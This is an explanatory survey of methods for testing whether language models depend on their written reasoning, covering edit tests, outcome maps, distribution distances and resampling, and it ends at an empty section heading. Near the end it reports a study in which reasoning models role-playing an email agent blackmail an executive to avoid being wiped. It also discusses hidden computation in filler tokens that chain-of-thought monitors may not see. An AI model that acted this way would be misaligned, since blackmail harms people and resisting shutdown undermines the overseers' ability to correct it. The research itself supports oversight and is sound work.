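# Testing whether AI models depend on their written reasoning in open-ended and agentic tasks

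## How reasoning tests work on multiple-choice questions

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before it gives an answer or takes an action. The model generates each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it, so the trace can affect the answer. But the model may instead settle the answer in its internal computation and write reasons that have no effect on it. Researchers test for this by changing the trace and checking whether the result changes too. They developed the tests on multiple-choice questions, where a changed result means that the model picked a different letter.

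### Reasoning models and agents

Users produced the first traces by adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to the question. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) distinguish these from the traces of reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. That training rewards the final answer and usually does not grade the trace, so it favors traces that lead to good answers.

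An agent is a model that can also act, for instance by querying a search engine or running a program. In the pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ReAct*, the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the resulting observation, and starts again. The full sequence of one run is the agent's trajectory. Yao and colleagues define a thought, or reasoning trace, as a step that does not affect the outside environment. It only lengthens the context, the text that the model reads before its next step, so it can matter only through what the model does after reading it.

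### Dependence, faithfulness and monitorability

A model depends on its reasoning trace to the degree that changing the trace changes what the model does next. A trace is faithful to the degree that it represents what produced the result. It is monitorable if a reader can tell from it what the model is doing, so monitorability varies with the reader. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is faithful but in French. A monitor that cannot read French cannot use it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways monitoring can fail: the trace may lack the relevant information, it may present the information in a form that is hard to follow, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement.

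*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) arranges these properties along a chain from the model's internal computation to the trace, then to the output, and finally to a monitor's verdict. Editing or truncating the trace gives evidence about dependence, the link between trace and output. Showing whether the trace matches the computation behind it, or whether a monitor can use it, requires separate evidence for each.

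A model can need its trace to reach the correct answer even when the trace doesn't reveal all the factors behind that answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) gave patient records to Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, which had to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a trace. Then they deleted the sentence stating the patient's sex and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right. If a model is right in 50% of runs with such a sentence and in 40% without it, the sentence must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct runs. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the traces almost never presented it as a reason.

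### The four edit tests

Most edit tests in use today go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a paper largely from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers designed each test to rule out one way a trace could be unfaithful, and did not offer any single test as proof that a trace is faithful.

Their main model had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and further training as a helpful assistant. It was a prompted model, not a reasoning model in the later sense. They chose eight multiple-choice tasks:

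- ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA: school science
- AQuA: algebra word problems
- LogiQA: logic questions from a Chinese civil service examination
- MMLU: exam questions from 57 subjects
- TruthfulQA: questions that invite common misconceptions
- HellaSwag: picking the right continuation of a text

For each question, they sampled 100 reasoning traces, asked the model for the single most likely answer after each trace, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer letter. The traces averaged four sentences, and each sentence counted as one step.

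*Early answering* tests whether the reasoning is post hoc, meaning the model produces it after the conclusion is settled. The experimenters cut the trace to nothing, then to its first sentence, then to its first two, and so on. At each cut, they have the model give a forced answer, which is an answer with no further reasoning. If the model chooses the same letter as it does after the complete trace, the remaining sentences did not change its answer.

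*Adding mistakes* tests the same hypothesis in another way. A second model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning so that it contains an error. The experimenters replace the original sentence with the faulty one, discard everything after it, and have the first model continue reasoning from there (a forced continuation). Then they ask for the letter of its answer. In one AQuA question, 30% of a fictional population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the task is to find what share of the whole population owns at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, option (D). The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, and the continuation arrived at 6%. None of the options was 6%, and the model chose (C), 4.67%.

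Lanham and colleagues note that when the model's result is not among the options, it often picks the closest one. In this case the closest option was 7.2%. If the model had picked it, the test would have recorded no change, even though the mistake had altered the whole calculation.

*Paraphrasing* tests for encoded reasoning, the possibility that word choice or punctuation carries information that helps the model but that a human reader cannot see. Another model, which is not shown the question, rewords the beginning of the trace, and the original model continues from the reworded text. If reasoning helps because of a hidden code, accuracy should fall. The experimenters did not reword whole traces because the last sentences almost always give away the answer.

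The *filler tokens* test checks whether written reasoning helps only because it gives the model extra computation. A longer text lets the model compute more before it answers, and some of that work might not show in the words. The experimenters replace the entire trace with dots, up to the length of the longest trace sampled for that question, and measure accuracy. Higher accuracy than when the model answers immediately would mean that it can do useful work without writing it down.

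### The same-answer curve and its score

For early answering, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model chose the same letter as it did with the complete trace, against the fraction of the trace kept. The curve must reach 100% when the whole trace is kept. If it stays near 100% throughout, the model would have given the same answer without the trace. If it stays low and climbs only near the end, the late sentences determined the answer.

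The area over the curve condenses this into one number, the size of the gap between the curve and the 100% line. A higher score means more dependence. Lanham and colleagues describe the score in words and print no formula, but the usual way to compute such an area is to join the points with straight lines. For traces of n steps, with s(k) as the share of unchanged answers when k steps remain, this gives

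score = 1 − (1/n) × the sum, for k from 1 to n, of [s(k−1) + s(k)] / 2

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 traces of five steps give these results:

| Steps kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the complete trace | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

The gaps to 100% are 60, 50, 40, 20, 10 and 0 points. Averaging each neighbouring pair of gaps gives 55, 45, 30, 15 and 5 points. The mean of those five numbers is 30, so the score is 0.30. Averaging the gaps at the five incomplete cuts would instead give 0.36, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers computed them in the same way.

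Traces differ in length, so Lanham and colleagues computed the area separately for each length and weighted it by the share of traces with that length. If 60% of the traces had five steps and scored 0.30, and the other 40% had three steps and scored 0.20, the task would score 0.26.

### What the tests found

The score varied greatly between tasks. The table shows Lanham and colleagues' results for both tests of post hoc reasoning, along with the model's accuracy.

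| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

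On AQuA, the trace changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On the three science tasks with the lowest rates, it did so less than 10% of the time. The most likely reason, also given in the paper, is that the model relies on its trace when it cannot do the task without one. This pattern later led to the objection that the score partly measures how accurate the model already is.

How much the model's answers depended on the trace had little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. LogiQA has the second-highest early-answering score, though reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one point. Reasoning lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, yet its early-answering score equals that of MMLU.

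Adding mistakes gave a higher score than early answering on all eight tasks. Some of that difference may be noise, because the model samples a new continuation after the mistake, and a new continuation can end in a different answer letter even without an edit. Separating this noise from the effect of the mistake requires a rerun baseline, which is how often the outcome differs when the model runs again with nothing edited. Lanham and colleagues plotted a similar baseline for their paraphrasing test, the chance that two independent traces agree, but they did not subtract a baseline from the adding-mistakes scores.

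The results were evidence against the other two hypotheses. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed accuracy on almost every task, which suggests that the benefit does not come from a hidden code. Filler tokens did not improve accuracy, and on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA they lowered it slightly.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, using only the test that removes the whole reasoning trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. In a separate set of addition problems, dependence fell as the models grew and as the sums got easier. A low score on a task can therefore mean that the model tested is capable enough to answer without writing out the steps, and a smaller model may still need them.

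### How the results have held up

All four tests are still in use. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), for example, applies them to compare reasoning in different languages. Newer models give similar results on the early-answering test. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced Qwen3 reasoning models to answer after every sentence of their much longer traces. After brief flips that soon reversed were filtered out, the answer never changed on about half of the multiple-choice questions. Averaged over all tasks, which also included numeric answers and tool use, the smallest model's answer changed in only 32% of cases.

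The filler-token result, by contrast, no longer holds in general. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems without written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 came between the problem and the answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a larger effect in the open model DeepSeek V3, whose accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. They could also read intermediate results from the model's internal state at the filler positions. These tasks were arithmetic and fact retrieval, not the eight tasks of 2023, but the results show that some models can do useful computation while processing text that contains no reasoning. A gain in accuracy when a model writes out its reasoning is therefore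 weaker evidence than it once seemed that the model depends on what the reasoning says.

Even with better models, an edit test cannot confirm that a trace is faithful without an independent view of the model's real reasoning, which Lanham and colleagues did not have. They state that reasoning that is not post hoc may still be unfaithful, and that post hoc reasoning may happen to be faithful. Korbak and colleagues add that such tests do not distinguish a model's need to reason in writing from its tendency to do so, and that most of these tests have used simple question answering.

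A second type of test changes the prompt rather than the trace, for instance by adding a hint that favours a wrong option. If the hint changes the answer, the experimenter checks whether the trace shows the hint's influence.

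## What a fixed set of answers supplies, and what can replace it

Tests that edit the trace and tests that change the prompt both need a way to tell whether the result changed. On a multiple-choice question, the experimenter compares two letters. Two essays, programs or agent runs are harder to compare, and some researchers hesitate to extend their findings to such tasks. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of hints in multiple-choice questions, warns that models may behave differently when the answer format is unconstrained. A stronger claim is that an edit test cannot work without a discrete answer.

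### The argument for a fixed set of answers

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An edit test compares what a model does after its original reasoning with what it does after edited reasoning.
2. The comparison requires an equivalence rule, which settles when two outputs count as the same.
3. Open-ended outputs differ almost every time, even when nobody edits anything, so a difference is no evidence that the edit had an effect.
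4. Only a fixed set of answers removes these incidental differences.
5. Therefore, an edit test needs a fixed set of answers.

Answer letters make the test much easier. They provide an undisputed rule for whether two answers are equivalent, since (B) matches only (B). They also keep the rerun baseline low, because a reasonably confident model usually picks the same letter twice.

Multiple-choice letters also let the experimenter interrupt the reasoning at any point and force an answer, as early answering requires. This works less well with essays, because a model told to start writing after two sentences of planning can do the rest of its thinking as it writes.

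The chance rate is also known, since a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. Finally, the distribution of answers is easy to estimate. The model assigns a probability to every letter, so one reading after a given trace gives the whole distribution. An experimenter who can only sample still needs few runs, because 100 samples give each letter's share with a standard error of at most five percentage points. Counting repeated answers wouldn't work for essays, because 100 samples would probably all be different.

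These advantages are real, but they do not make the argument valid. It is true that a single difference between two essays proves nothing, but the experimenter can measure how often essays differ without an edit, then check whether the edit raises that rate. Any rule that sorts outputs into categories can also remove incidental differences, just as a fixed set of answers does. For their addition problems, Lanham and colleagues gave the model no options to choose from. The model wrote an integer between two tags, and they compared the integers.

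### Dependence as a distance between distributions

An outcome map is a rule that turns each raw output into the outcome the experimenter compares. It might reduce an essay to its recommendation, or a program to a list of the tests it passed and failed. Every outcome map also defines an equivalence rule, under which two outputs count as the same if the map gives them the same outcome.

Let P be the distribution of outcomes when the model continues from its original reasoning, and Q the distribution when it continues from the edited reasoning. The model's dependence on the edited part, under that outcome map, is the distance between P and Q. A common choice is the total variation distance:

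distance = ½ × the sum, over all outcomes o, of |P(o) − Q(o)|

The total variation distance between P and Q is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. It equals the smallest share of runs whose outcome would have to change to turn P into Q. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the difference between the two rates.

Researchers already classify free text with yes-or-no questions. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a hint into the traces of three reasoning models and measured how many responses still included an expected element. It sampled 100 responses per model for each of 50 queries, both with and without a hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) scored edits in a simulated scenario by how much they changed how often the model resorted to blackmail.

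The definition also allows outcomes finer than a letter. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of replacing a reasoning step by the drop in the log-probability of the original answer:

effect of step i = log p(answer | question, original trace) − log p(answer | question, trace with step i replaced)

If the probability of the original answer falls from 0.95 to 0.60, the most likely letter stays the same, but this measure records a drop of 0.46 (in natural logarithms). It works for any answer text because a language model assigns a probability to every string. For long answers, though, an edit that changes only which wording the model prefers will also lower the probability of the original text.

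An edit test needs an outcome map that the experimenter fixes before looking at the results, and a rerun baseline under the same map. If the map isn't fixed in advance, the experimenter could search the essays for a phrase that happens to occur only after the edit, and with enough text there will nearly always be one. Trying 20 unrelated maps, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

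The other advantages of multiple-choice letters are convenient but not essential. Early-answering tests must force the model to answer, but tests that add a mistake to the reasoning can let it finish its work. A chance rate helps interpret accuracy, and the rerun baseline does the same for disagreement. When outcomes vary more, the experimenter can take more samples or sort the outcomes into broader categories.

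Answer letters also have a disadvantage as outcomes, because every change of letter counts the same. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), an audit of medical reasoning, criticises standard scores for counting a switch from a mild to an urgent condition the same as any other switch. An outcome map for diagnoses could instead record how urgent each condition is.

### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model recommends what a town should do with an old bridge. Its reasoning contains an estimate of the repair cost, and the experimenter replaces that estimate with a much higher one. Many runs from each version of the reasoning give these recommendations:

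| Recommendation | Original reasoning | Edited reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Repair, because it is cheaper | 80% | 30% |
| Repair, because the bridge is historic | 10% | 50% |
| Replace, because a new bridge is safer | 10% | 20% |

Suppose also that the model can word each recommendation in 1,000 equally likely ways. The experimenter could compare the exact texts, have a judge compare their meanings, or ask the model for only a letter, (A) for repair or (B) for replace.

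Take the comparison of meanings. Two runs from the original reasoning agree when both fall in the same row, which has probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. They disagree in the other 34% of cases, and this is the rerun baseline. An original run and an edited run agree with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.31, so they disagree in 69% of cases. The same calculation for the other maps gives:

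| Outcome map | Rerun disagreement | Edited disagreement | Excess | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 99.93% | 99.97% | 0.04 points | 0.50 |
| Meaning | 34% | 69% | 35 points | 0.50 |
| Letter | 18% | 26% | 8 points | 0.10 |

Only the amount by which edited disagreement exceeds the rerun baseline can count as an effect of the edit. The exact text almost always differs after the edit, but it differs just as often when nobody edits the reasoning, so this disagreement is practically no evidence of dependence. Here the excess is largest when outputs are compared by meaning, because the edit mostly changed the model's reason for repairing the bridge.

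Subtracting the rerun disagreement from the edited disagreement can still miss a change. If a model recommends repair in half of its original runs and in all of its edited runs, both disagreement rates are 50%, and the excess is zero. Rerunning the edited reasoning as well, and subtracting the average of the two rerun rates, fixes this. In this example, the edited runs never disagree with each other, so the average baseline is 25% and the excess becomes 25 points. In general, the corrected excess equals half the sum of the squared differences between P and Q, so it is zero only if the distributions are the same.

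A judge who compares the meanings of texts two at a time may find that text 1 matches text 2 and text 2 matches text 3, but that text 1 does not match text 3. Such judgments do not sort the texts into categories, so strictly speaking they do not define an outcome map. The experimenter can still compare the rates of disagreement with and without the edit.

### Disruption from the edit itself

A rerun baseline removes sampling noise, but an edit can also change the outcome just by making the trace unlike the model's usual reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) tests a model that decides whether to act or abstain. Cutting its reasoning short changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing the reasoning with neutral filler changed 40.3%. The paper concludes that much of the raw rate of change comes from disrupting the format, and it estimates the effect of the content as the difference between the two conditions,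 about 13 points.

A more direct control is a placebo edit, which alters the text but should not alter the result. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, include such edits in their arithmetic and logic tasks. The medical audit combines both kinds of edit in one score:

score = ½ × (rate of changed answers after edits that should matter) + ½ × (1 − rate of changed answers after edits that should not)

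A model that changes its answer equally often in both cases scores 0.5, whether it does so 5% or 60% of the time. The same control would work for an essay or a tool call, as long as the experimenter can say beforehand which edits should matter.

### What a coarse outcome can hide

In the bridge example, the distance between the distributions is 0.50 for meaning but only 0.10 for the letter. This illustrates the data-processing inequality, by which applying the same function to the outcomes of two distributions can never increase the distance between them. For total variation, this is because merging two outcomes adds their changes in probability, and changes in opposite directions cancel. The probability of repairing the bridge because it is cheaper fell by 50 percentage points, and the probability of repairing it because it is historic rose by 40, so the total probability of "repair" fell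 by only 10.

A coarse outcome map can hide dependence but cannot create it, because an edit that changes how often a model recommends repair must also change the distribution of the full texts. If the recommendation stays the same, the argument or evidence in the text may still have changed, just as edited reasoning may change a robot's actions without changing how often it succeeds. A null result on a coarse outcome therefore does not show that the model ignored its reasoning.

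The inequality holds only if the same map is applied to both sets of runs and uses only the outputs. A judge who knows which reasoning was edited could introduce a difference that the outputs do not contain. The inequality also applies to the true distributions, not to estimates from small samples, where chance alone produces differences. It does not apply to excess disagreement, which in the example rises from 0.04 points when outputs are compared by exact text to 35 points when they are compared by meaning. Comparing exact text loses no information in principle, but with thousands of possible wordings the experimenter would need a very large sample to see the change.

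*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) provides a real case of a coarse outcome hiding a difference. Zaman and Srivastava altered facts in a model to create two versions that give the same answer for different reasons. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version answers no because she is a researcher, and the other because she is a lawyer. Each explanation is faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other. A metric succeeds on such a pair if it scores the faithful explanation higher.

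With Qwen 2.5 7B, early answering succeeded on 3% of the fact-checking pairs when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and on 75% when it recorded the change in the answer's probability. Ties count as failures, so the 3% is probably low because both explanations in many pairs received the same yes-or-no score.

But the finer outcome did not make the test reliable. On the same task with another model, Gemma 2 9B, the probability version succeeded on only 42% of pairs, while guessing would give 50%. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a truncated explanation may be unfamiliar text to the model, which can lower the answer's probability for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. None of the seven metrics they tested did better than guessing on every task with both models.

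### Accuracy and letter bias in multiple-choice scores

Multiple-choice scores are hard to interpret, which weakens the case for using them as a standard for judging other outcomes. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) raised an early challenge in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. They repeated Lanham and colleagues' comparison of model sizes on three families of open models, measuring how often a model picks the same letter with and without a trace. A high rate had served as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

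The smallest model, a version of Pythia with 70 million parameters, picked the same letter on 99.6% of AQuA questions. It was biased toward certain letters and was not working out the answers internally, since it got only about 25% right with five options to choose from. On TruthfulQA, where the dataset always lists the correct answer first, its accuracy without a trace was 100%. After Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, this fell to 26%.

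To correct for the bias, they divided the score by a measure of how attached the model is to particular letters:

normalised score = (share of questions with the same letter with and without a trace) / (share with the same letter before and after shuffling the options, both without a trace)

Before the correction, a linear fit between the score and accuracy across models and tasks explained only 2.5% of the variation (R² = 0.025). After the correction, it explained 74%. Bentham and colleagues therefore caution against using the score to measure faithfulness, because doing so would imply that a more accurate model automatically has less faithful reasoning.

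Part of this link follows from arithmetic. On ARC Easy, Lanham and colleagues' model was right on 96% of questions both with and without a trace, so it must have given the same answer on at least 92% of them. On AQuA, where its accuracies were 28% without a trace and 43% with one, there is no such minimum. The correction strengthens the link further. A model that always picks (A) gives the same letter with and without a trace and after every shuffle, so its normalised score is 100% / 100% = 1. A model that always finds the right one of four options keeps the same letter after only about a quarter of the shuffles, so its score is about 100% / 25% = 4.

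The critique is weaker when the score is used to measure dependence, because a model that answers correctly with or without its trace does not need the trace. The accuracy problem affects any question with one right answer, whether that answer is a letter or a number. An essay question with many acceptable answers is a better test in this respect, because two acceptable answers need not agree.

Accuracy can also enter through the choice of cases. Some researchers run their analysis only on questions that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan worked out what this does to the score. Let A be 1 if the model's answer changes appropriately after an edit and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if its original answer was correct. The score on correct cases then exceeds the score on all cases by

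gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when A and C tend to occur together. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right and responds appropriately to the edit on 48 of those, but on only 20 of the 40 it got wrong. Its score is 80% on the correct cases and 68% on all of them, a gap of 12 points. In Pan and Pan's main experiment, 1,000 arithmetic problems with the model GLM-5.3, the gap was 7.4 points. It was positive in all four model set-ups they tested.

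They could include the wrong answers because a program computed the correct result of each edited problem. They note that natural-language tasks generally have no unique, checkable answer after an edit. Without such an answer, an experimenter running an open-ended test can show that the result changed but not that it changed in the right way. Multiple-choice letters do not solve this. In Lanham and colleagues' television problem, no option matched the result of the edited calculation, which a free numeric answer would have recorded.

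### Agreement with human labels

Researchers can also check edit tests against human judgments of individual traces. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 traces from four models answering questions from LogiQA, TruthfulQA, AQuA and the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Two experts labelled each trace as faithful or unfaithful, looking for signs such as skipped steps or one-sided explanations. They discussed disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve.

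For the edit tests, an unchanged answer counted as a sign of unfaithfulness. Shen and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The correction matters when one label is rare. On AQuA with GPT-4o-mini, early answering matched the experts on 89% of traces, yet its kappa was −0.05. For adding mistakes, the values were:

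| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| AQuA | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Biomedical | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.06 | −0.15 |

AQuA should suit this test well because each step of an algebra problem usually depends on the one before. Yet kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.54 across models, so the same edit, scored on the same kind of multiple-choice answer, gave a fairly useful signal for one model and very little for another.

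Low agreement with the experts does not prove that the edit test is at fault, because the experts read only the visible text and had no access to the computation behind it. Language models prompted to judge faithfulness agreed with the experts more, with kappas of 0.45 to 0.67 on AQuA for the judge that assessed whole traces, but they read the same text for similar signs.

The labels are also correlated with accuracy. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) re-analysed the released data and found that 69% of the traces labelled unfaithful had wrong answers. (Shen and colleagues' own counts give 52%.) They measured each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random unfaithful trace as more suspect than a random faithful one, where 0.5 is guessing. Using only whether the answer was wrong gave 0.696. A score based on removing steps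 gave 0.349, so it tended to rank faithful traces as more suspect than unfaithful ones.

That score averages how much the probability of the answer changes when each step is removed, and a larger change is supposed to indicate a more faithful trace. But among correct answers, the average was 0.230 for traces labelled faithful and 0.405 for those labelled unfaithful. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while a rationalisation closely tied to its answer is harder to repair. If they are right, low dependence on individual steps is sometimes a sign of sound reasoning.

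*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) avoids human labels by using tasks designed so that their outputs reveal which intermediate computations the model must have performed. Across 3,066 traces from ten models, most existing metrics performed close to chance, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.70 on whole traces. The experts' reliance on visible text therefore cannot fully explain the poor agreement in FaithCoT-Bench.

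## Editing long reasoning when the model can repair the edit

Lanham and colleagues' reasoning traces averaged four sentences, which left the model little room to recover from an inserted mistake. Reasoning models may write more than a hundred sentences and often check their work, so they can undo an edit before they reach a result. This makes an unchanged answer or action harder to interpret.

### What an unchanged result can mean

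Suppose an experimenter changes or deletes a step in a long trace, lets the model continue, and gets the same result as before. There are several possible explanations:

- The model ignored the change (bypass).
- It openly corrected the change in its later reasoning (repair).
- It corrected the change without writing that it had done so.
- It wrote the deleted idea again later on.
- Other steps in the trace supported the same result.

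Of the possible responses to an edit, only bypass means that the model ignored the edited step. Researchers have measured how often some of these responses occur on tasks with checkable results.

Models often repair edited reasoning openly, in the text they write next. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine reasoning models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's own trace at five points and made one of seven changes there, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a false mathematical fact, or replacing a step with a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued eight times from each altered trace. In most conditions, the models still solved nearly all the problems in at least five of the eight continuations. After a Wikipedia passage about slavery,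 one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to solving it.

The edits had a large effect on the reasoning, even though the answers stayed stable. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share rose sharply after most of the edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. The Wikipedia paragraph also lengthened every model's mathematics traces, by at least 53% on average.

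Repair is harder to detect when the model doesn't write down the correction. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. In one case the error led to a result of $20 at the end of the reasoning, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. The three models trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 gave a correct answer after leaving the error uncorrected in their reasoning on 55% to 78% of grade-school problems.

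The models might have ignored the trace and solved the problem again while writing the answer. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question, leaving only the corrupted trace, and the models still got some answers right. This shows that a model can correct an error using the trace alone, but not that the models did so when they could also see the question. So readers cannot always tell from the trace whether a model bypassed it or repaired an error in it.

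### Forced answers and forced continuation

Forcing an answer leaves the model no room to repair an edit in writing, but it can miss steps whose effect comes later. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) gives the example of a model asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first works toward an answer of 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model starts converting the number to decimal, which eventually leads it to 19.

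When the researchers let the model continue from each point in the trace, its expected accuracy rose sharply at the sentence where it planned to convert the number. Forcing an immediate answer did not show this increase, because the model had planned the conversion but not yet done it.

Using both methods on the same edit can separate some of the explanations. If the forced answer changes but the final answer does not, the model probably used the edit and later repaired it. If only the final answer changes, the edited step probably set a direction that affected the answer only after further reasoning. If neither changes, bypass is more likely, though other steps may still have made up for the edited one. Where forcing an answer is impractical, as with essays, the experimenter has to rely on continuation and deal with repair another way.

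### Resampling from each sentence

Resampling lets the model write the replacement text itself. To test a sentence S, Bogdan and colleagues kept everything before it and generated 100 continuations, or rollouts, each beginning with a new sentence T in place of S. They compared the final answers with those from 100 rollouts that kept S. If T meant the same as S, the rollout revealed little about the effect of removing S, so they left it out. The importance of S is then

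importance(S) = D[outcomes when T differs in meaning from S ‖ outcomes when S is kept]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions:

D[P ‖ Q] = the sum, over all outcomes o, of P(o) × log(P(o) / Q(o))

In an invented example, the model is right in 60% of rollouts with the sentence and 40% without it. The divergence is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.08 in natural logarithms, while the total variation distance is 0.20. Unlike the total variation distance, the divergence has no upper limit, and it is infinite if some outcome occurs without the sentence but never with it.

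Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The traces came from ten mathematics questions that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so its accuracy could rise or fall. Sentences that stated a plan, or expressed uncertainty and backtracked, had the highest importance. Calculations and recalled facts had lower importance, although calculations were the most common type of sentence. A second model with 8 billion parameters gave similar results.

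Calculations had ranked highest when measured by forced answers. A calculation gives the model a number it can report at once, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable. If the experimenter removes the calculation, the model is likely to redo it.

The outcome need not be the final answer. Bogdan and colleagues also measured the effect of S on a later sentence F:

effect of S on F = P(F appears when S is kept) − P(F appears when a different sentence replaces S)

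Here "F appears" means that the rollout contains a sentence close enough to F in meaning. In a problem about page numbers, the model wrote that a difference between two counts seemed quite large. Writing this sentence made the model 32 percentage points more likely to go through its steps again. The calculation doesn't require an answer, so it would also work for planning an essay.

### Ideas that return after deletion

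Resampling a single sentence does not stop the model from stating the same idea two sentences later. *Thought Branches*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, measures how persistently an idea comes back:

1. Resample from the position of the sentence.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If the two are similar enough, add one to the count and resample from the new sentence's position.
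4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or at a fixed limit.

The final count is the sentence's resilience. The rollouts in which the idea never returns also give a stricter version of importance:

strict importance(S) = D[outcomes when no sentence from that point on resembles S ‖ outcomes when S is kept]

The researchers applied both measures to a scenario adapted from one by Anthropic researchers. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. The emails reveal that the company will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models, and generated 100 rollouts for every sentence.

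Another language model sorted each response into one of six categories: explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception, a professional appeal, or acceptance. It also labelled the sentences of the reasoning trace by function, such as planning, spotting leverage, or self-preservation.

Self-preservation sentences, such as a statement that the model's survival comes before ethics, had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four rounds of resampling. Their strict importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to threaten the executive with exposure, scored higher. The simpler measure had shown little difference between sentence types.

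A divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a total variation distance of at most 0.04, so removing these sentences changed the outcome in no more than about 4% of runs. Chance alone usually produces a larger divergence, averaging about 0.01 between two sets of 100 runs from the same yes-or-no distribution if both outcomes are reasonably common. The averages in *Thought Branches* may be so low because almost all runs from these points in the trace ended the same way, which would leave little for any sentence to change.

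The researchers suggest that the self-preservation sentences were rationalisations that did not drive the blackmail. A tendency to avoid being wiped could still affect the model's actions without any such sentence, because the threat of a wipe is already in the emails. The researchers do not treat the result as definitive evidence about self-preservation, and they tested this question in only one scenario.

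### Text the model could have written itself

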